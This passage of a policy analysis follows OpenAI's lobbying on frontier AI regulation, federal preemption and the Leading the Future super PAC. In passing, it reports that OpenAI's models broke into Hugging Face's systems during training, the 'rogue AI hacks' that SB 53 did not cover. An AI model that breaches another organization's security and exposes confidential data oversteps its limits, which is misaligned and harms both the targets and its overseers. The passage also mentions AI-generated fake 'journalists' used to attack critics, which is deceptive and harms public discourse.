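The blueprint differs greatly from Lehane's March 2025 submission, which offered a voluntary partnership with CAISI in exchange for relief from state laws, with no federal duties to replace them. The blueprint makes both testing and safety duties mandatory. The 2025 offer also included liability protections, whereas the blueprint says that liability rules "should not provide blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones. The preemption proposal is almost unchanged. In both versions it concerns frontier safety and leaves most other state AI laws alone.

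The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that OpenAI had listed its proposed duties together even though some can't work until others are in place. OpenAI says CAISI needs money and staff before it takes on mandatory testing, but doesn't say whether preemption should wait for that testing to begin. If preemption took effect the day the law passed, the public could lose the state laws years before CAISI was ready to evaluate anything. The other federal duties would fill much of that gap, but only if they took effect immediately.

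### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Sam Altman took the blueprint to Capitol Hill on 3 June and met leaders of both parties, Semafor reported. The next day Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It, too, would have turned much of the state template into federal law. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

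The draft would preempt state laws on developing a model but not those on using or deploying one. OpenAI's blueprint instead defined the laws to be preempted by their subject, and it proposed no expiry date. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. That law would probably survive under OpenAI's wording because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. A state law against releasing a dangerous frontier model, however, might survive under the draft but not under the blueprint.

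The line between development and deployment is also hard to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains or tests a model before release, and that a court would then have to decide whether the law regulates development or deployment.

The draft's federal testing program was voluntary, which made it weaker on testing than OpenAI's proposal. Its audit rules were stronger, because licensed auditors would have reported every six months on whether a developer was complying and whether its safeguards were adequate. Its definition of a critical safety incident did not require actual harm, so it might have covered an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which SB 53 did not cover. The draft set penalties of up to $1 million a day.

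Safety groups mostly objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the minimum set by states into a federal maximum and called preemption a "generational mistake". Trahan's office replied that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. This was a real concession because states would keep some power over developers, but they could not have written stricter rules for three years. Roll Call also noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

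Lehane called the draft a "productive step forward" and many of its provisions "worthy of support", without saying which ones. Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act in late July. In a release from Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, who had supported the draft, described the new bill as targeted and said it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork" with uniform standards.

### The August request and the pause mechanism

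SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report its models' July break-in at Hugging Face, but the company disclosed it. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined narrowly as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

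The Next Web described OpenAI as the first major lab to seek changes to the law. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers, and it helps for them to hear it from OpenAI. He also found the company's claim to support SB 53 "a little funny", given its behavior in 2025.

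It is unclear whether California acted on the request, which came in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time for amendments. OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models in training if the changes failed. In early September, Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Senator Wiener thought Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower law over SB 1047. SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year, so the proposal could return.

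Lehane went further in an interview with the Guardian that August. He said people should prepare for "ongoing, persistent" attacks from AI systems and called for a national law with mandatory safety standards and a built-in pause mechanism. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, he also wanted developers to demonstrate safety first. By then, OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run on hold.

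A pause mechanism is hard to reconcile with the June blueprint, under which CAISI could not block a release. In his published remarks, Lehane did not make clear who would trigger a pause, or on what evidence. If the government could order one, OpenAI had dropped one of the blueprint's main limits within three months. If the developer decided, the law would add little to what OpenAI was already doing voluntarily. In his September post, Lehane asked for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation and promised to keep supporting state bills until Congress acted.

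### Conviction, advantage or control

There is a fair case that OpenAI changed its mind. It endorsed audits, and it asked for rules on training after its own models caused an incident. Its requests in 2026 were more demanding than anything it had offered in 2025. But by then it also had more to gain from regulation, because voters had turned against AI and, as Lehane said, government rules give the public confidence. Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, was unimpressed by the industry's new enthusiasm, noting that less than a year earlier some of the companies asking for regulation had been pushing to overturn most state AI laws.

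Another explanation is that costly rules keep out smaller rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that monitoring models in training could create a "moat" around established companies, though he said the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had said that its own new safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But the laws' revenue and computing thresholds exempt most small companies, which makes this explanation less persuasive. The competitors most affected, such as Google and Anthropic, can afford to comply. Kimura's argument depends on states lowering those thresholds later.

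The best-supported explanation is that OpenAI wants rules it helped to write. Lehane came close to saying so when he told Politico that the only open question was the kind of regulation. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* concluded that AI companies "are now dictating their own rules". That overstates their control, since Illinois passed an audit requirement that Calvin did not expect OpenAI to accept. OpenAI could also want influence and have sincerely changed its view. A better test of its sincerity would be its response to a state bill that goes well beyond the shared template and that its lobbyists did not help to draft. Lehane's complaints about policy creep suggest that he would oppose such a bill.

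### Congress at the end of 2026

Congress had still not passed a general AI law by early December. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred Obernolte's bill to two committees on 23 July. In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating a separate bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the Senate bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would override state AI laws. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. OpenAI had asked Congress not to give CAISI that power. By mid-September, the senators had not published the bill's text and were still arguing about who would run the tests.

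Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms and will take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the result won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Lehane had said in August that a national law might come in early 2027, with the new Congress. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

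## The Leading the Future super PAC and OpenAI's election strategy

In August 2025, the month Lehane wrote to Newsom, a group of AI investors and executives launched a much more aggressive campaign, which OpenAI says is not its own. Fortune (2025) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing Leading the Future (LTF), a $100 million super PAC network. LTF would support politicians of both parties who were friendly to the AI industry and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. It wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

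### The network and its money

Zac Moffat and Josh Vlasto, a longtime Democratic operative, run Leading the Future (LTF). It works through two affiliated super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. By July 2026, Think Big had spent more than $15 million across ten House races and American Mission more than $8 million across 18 House and Senate races, according to the Revolving Door Project. LTF also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit led by Nathan Leamer that campaigns on policy and doesn't have to name its donors.

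Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the crypto super PAC. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake built an enormous fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted, and spent money on allies and potential allies in both parties. Much of its power comes from fear, because a legislator who has watched a colleague lose may decide that regulating crypto isn't worth the risk.

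Lehane helped set up Fairshake before he joined OpenAI, and Vlasto was its main spokesperson. Obsolete, a newsletter hostile to OpenAI's leadership, cites a New Yorker profile by Charles Duhigg as its source on Lehane's role. Nathan Calvin of Encode says that Lehane "effectively created" Fairshake and that Leading the Future has a very similar structure.

The LTF network told NOTUS that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, including money for its nonprofits. But its super PACs reported only $50.8 million to federal regulators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Part of the gap is probably nonprofit money, which doesn't appear in those filings, and part may be pledges. LTF was expecting another $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna, who had already given $25 million.

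The Brockmans' $25 million was about half of what the super PACs had reported by the end of 2025. By June 2026 it was about a third of the $75 million that The Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said LTF had raised. Nearly all the rest came from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who had given $25 million each by then. By the network's own, larger count, the Brockmans' share was a fifth. That is still a lot for one couple, and the promise of another $25 million would have given LTF's managers a good reason to keep them happy.

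Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation, says the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

### Alex Bores and the anonymous accounts

LTF's most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in the state's 12th District. LTF spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher.

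Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit arm of the Public First network, WIRED reported in July. Sledge writes that Anthropic gives to the nonprofit on the condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

There is only weak evidence that the Bores race was a win for LTF. Bores lost even though outside AI money supporting him was nearly twice what LTF spent against him, so voters may simply have preferred Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so beating Bores did not keep the issue out of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores thought the money had made AI a more prominent issue. LTF may still have frightened other legislators, which was the point of the Fairshake model, but it is hard to measure how many bills they decided not to write as a result.

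Fortune (2026) concluded after the primary that AI companies had gotten very little for their money across 35 elections. By then, groups favoring more safety rules had outspent Leading the Future and its allies by nearly $28 million to $22 million.

LTF and Build American AI also tried to change public opinion, including through a $10 million campaign in 2025 calling for federal preemption. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz revealed that a marketing agency working for Build American AI was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. Lorenz knew about the campaign because the agency had tried to recruit her. She reported that the agency said it answered directly to Vlasto.

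Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that posed as opponents of each other. One mocked people who worry about AI. The other, "John Doomer", pretended to be one of those people and posted an image of an assault rifle two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. People associated with LTF had blamed violent language of this kind for attacks on Altman. Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind the accounts.

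Johnston had also found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI-generated "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. LTF said a vendor had used the service without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. That may be true, but LTF's managers hired the vendors, and blaming them twice in a few weeks makes the managers look careless.

### Lehane's part in the network

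An OpenAI spokesperson said Lehane "was consulted when the PAC was getting stood up last year" but had no current involvement in LTF, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Gizmodo relayed a Wall Street Journal report that he took part in early conversations about founding the PAC. Brockman and Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, also took part. Transformer adds that Lehane's advice covered the partisan affiliates and Build American AI as well as the main super PAC. Lehane told WIRED that he had advised Brockman on his political spending only "in a very general way".

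It is less certain whether Lehane chose Vlasto to help lead LTF. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believe he did, and that neither OpenAI nor LTF denied it when asked. The lack of a denial is weak evidence, and Transformer did not identify anyone who had seen Lehane make the choice. But the claim is plausible because the two men had worked closely on Fairshake.

Critics also allege that Lehane or OpenAI still steers the network. The Tech Oversight Project calls LTF his "brainchild" and treats it and OpenAI as parts of the same effort. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that, as he understood it, Lehane could "kill" LTF in its current form, and he invited anyone to correct him. Obsolete treats the fact that nobody did as significant, but the lack of a correction to a social media post is weak evidence.

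Leading the Future says that Moffat and Vlasto alone make every decision about candidates, policy and operations. Lehane says he has given the group no feedback since it launched and has tried to "let them be their own independent outside thing". There is no public evidence that he has given the group an order.

But Lehane would not need to give orders to influence the network. He helped design it, his company's president was one of its three largest donors, and its managers could read OpenAI's public policy positions. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said that congressional offices routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what LTF wants. If so, OpenAI got some of the benefit of LTF's threats and much of the blame for them, whether or not it had any control over LTF.

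### The June 2026 statement and Leamer's texts

On 1 June, OpenAI tried to end the confusion by publishing *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that it did not "direct the activities of LTF, or have visibility into their operations", and that the Brockmans supported LTF in a personal capacity. It also said that no outside political group spoke for it, and criticized "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one, days before Build American AI admitted its link to the anonymous accounts.

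The post says employees may advise political organizations in their personal capacities, but it does not mention Lehane or disclose that he, OpenAI's head of political strategy, had advised on the creation of Leading the Future. That is a serious omission from a statement meant to explain the relationship.

Leamer had described the relationship differently on 3 May, when he texted Transformer: "I'm funded by four separate entities … OpenAI is just one of them." When Transformer later asked how the leaders divided their work, he replied that "the corporate funders all have a say" but dealt directly with Moffat and Vlasto, who run LTF, which funds his group.

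A Leading the Future spokesperson denied that the super PAC or any affiliate had "ever received funding from OpenAI". An OpenAI spokesperson said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. That would fit the denials, since the Brockmans gave to LTF and LTF funded Build American AI, so their money could have reached Leamer's group without their donating to it directly. In that case, OpenAI told the truth about its finances, but the director of an LTF affiliate still thought of the company as a funder with influence. Alternatively, OpenAI may have paid Build American AI directly, in which case both organizations lied. Leamer's texts don't prove this, but outsiders can't rule it out from public records because the nonprofit can keep its donors secret.

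The network's later positions are another reason to suspect coordination with OpenAI. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, the Illinois audit law, soon after OpenAI did. LTF then endorsed the RAISE Act, having spent millions against one of its authors. But these endorsements could also have been concessions that gave up little, since legislators had already passed SB 315 and New York had already enacted the RAISE Act. LTF also continued to fund candidates who opposed strict regulation, which was closer to Andreessen Horowitz's approach than to OpenAI's. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz had opposed both state bills. Two of LTF's main funders now wanted different things from it, so it is unlikely that either had full control.

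### Staff pressure and Brockman's second $25 million

Many OpenAI employees disliked LTF. Some raised concerns with Lehane's team about the network and the company's support for SB 3444, the Illinois bill that would have limited developers' liability. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC.

The June statement followed. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Kwon previewed it for employees. The statement reassured some of them. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees could now show it to congressional staff. Lehane also distanced himself from LTF in interviews, saying OpenAI wasn't "so much into the tactics".

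By July, seven other OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to counter LTF, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). The sum was much smaller than Brockman's $25 million, but researchers rarely fund a campaign against their own company's president.

Ten days after the June statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that LTF had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had "no plans to donate more at this time". The New York Times first reported this on 30 September, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

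Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Brockman's message supports this, since he said he was concerned about the effect on staff. But LTF had told the Times to expect the second donation in the first quarter of 2026, and that quarter had ended before the meeting with Lehane in May. Either the pressure began earlier than the public accounts suggest, or Brockman was already having doubts. In a May interview, he said he did not agree with all of LTF's spending decisions.

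LTF had enough money despite his withdrawal. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) put its reserves at $31 million in July. By late October it had $34 million and was struggling to find races where its support would help.

### The November results

By autumn, voters were angry about data centers and worried about their jobs. Sledge's analysis of federal records, published five days before the election, found that AI super PACs on both sides had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries. LTF eventually spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

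Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future (LTF) spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. This was the network's largest expenditure on a competitive race, but she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either AI network lost. LTF ended the election with just over $20 million unspent.

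Counting wins would make this record look better. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how Fairshake did this with its own record. Fairshake's spokesman said it had supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and that about half of its $154.5 million went to losing candidates. Spending on safe seats can still buy goodwill from future members of Congress, but winning them is little evidence that a super PAC can decide an election.

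LTF's strategy depends on politicians believing that opposing the AI industry is dangerous, but the November results made supporting it look more dangerous. The national swing to Democrats was part of the reason, and it would have hurt many Republican candidates regardless of who funded them. Even so, the results made it hard to disagree with Altman, who had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

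### Lehane's advice to candidates

Lehane's own electoral strategy is about what candidates should say. He set it out in a January 2026 essay on how to win as an "AI populist," which OpenAI published in its newsletter. In *Special Edition*, Lehane says he was sharing advice he had given in his "personal capacity" to candidates who had asked for it.

He told them to reject both "accelerationists", who trust the market to sort everything out, and "doomer elites", who want a small group to control AI. The first label seems to fit some of LTF's supporters, and the second is probably aimed at Anthropic, though he doesn't name it. His "third path" was to develop AI quickly while giving ordinary people more access to it and a share of the gains.

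Some of Lehane's policies are more radical than one would expect from a corporate lobbyist. He suggested a new kind of company in which the public would own roughly a third, and that workers share in the value they create with AI. He also wanted age checks, no companion bots for children, and a single national safety standard.

But several of his ideas would help OpenAI directly. Guaranteeing every American a baseline level of AI before 2030 would create an enormous market for companies that sell it, and "massive investment" in energy and data infrastructure would help OpenAI train and run its models. Lehane also presented the roughly 30 percent stake held by OpenAI's governing foundation as a precedent for public ownership, but voters have no say in how the foundation uses its shares.

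He returned to the argument in a memo, "2028: The AI Election", which Politico published on 2 November, the day before the midterms. Lehane (2026), in *Special Edition*, compares 2028 with 1932, when Franklin Roosevelt offered a New Deal to people who felt powerless in an industrial economy. He now places the third path between people who want AI to develop "without speed limits" and people who would leave control to "a self-appointed elite". The mention of speed limits is a change from January, when he criticized people who wanted to "slow or stop AI", but it fits the pause mechanism he called for in August.

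According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, Lehane poses five questions that candidates must answer, about human control and safety, competition with China, taxes, the cost of living, and jobs and children. On control, he insists that AI is a machine without feelings and that human judgment must remain paramount.

He supports the argument with polling that he says he has seen or done himself, so the numbers deserve some caution. He writes that voters prefer a candidate who leads their party on AI policy to one who follows it, by a 25-point margin. He also reports that 66 percent of respondents support continued development and 24 percent want a pause. But the 66 percent includes 53 percent who want stronger safeguards and oversight, leaving only 13 percent who support development without them. In total, 77 percent want either stronger safeguards or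 a pause. The polling therefore supports regulation more than the light-touch approach LTF was created to defend.

His strongest warning is about data centers. He imagines Democratic candidates at an early 2028 event raising their hands to support a moratorium on building new ones. Six months later in this scenario, the United States loses its lead to China because it lacks computing power. He compares supporting a moratorium to voting for the Iraq War in 2002. He also says OpenAI's analysts found likely Chinese influence operations spreading claims that AI construction was raising household electricity bills.

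The Iraq comparison is about a vote that seems safe when cast but later ruins a candidate. It could turn out to be right, but only if China wins suddenly and voters blame the moratorium. Foreign propaganda about electricity bills doesn't make residents' complaints about them false. The day after Politico published the memo, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Lehane concedes that opposition to data centers helped Democrats gain ground in 2026, so he is asking them to give up a position that just won them votes, on behalf of a company that needs the data centers.
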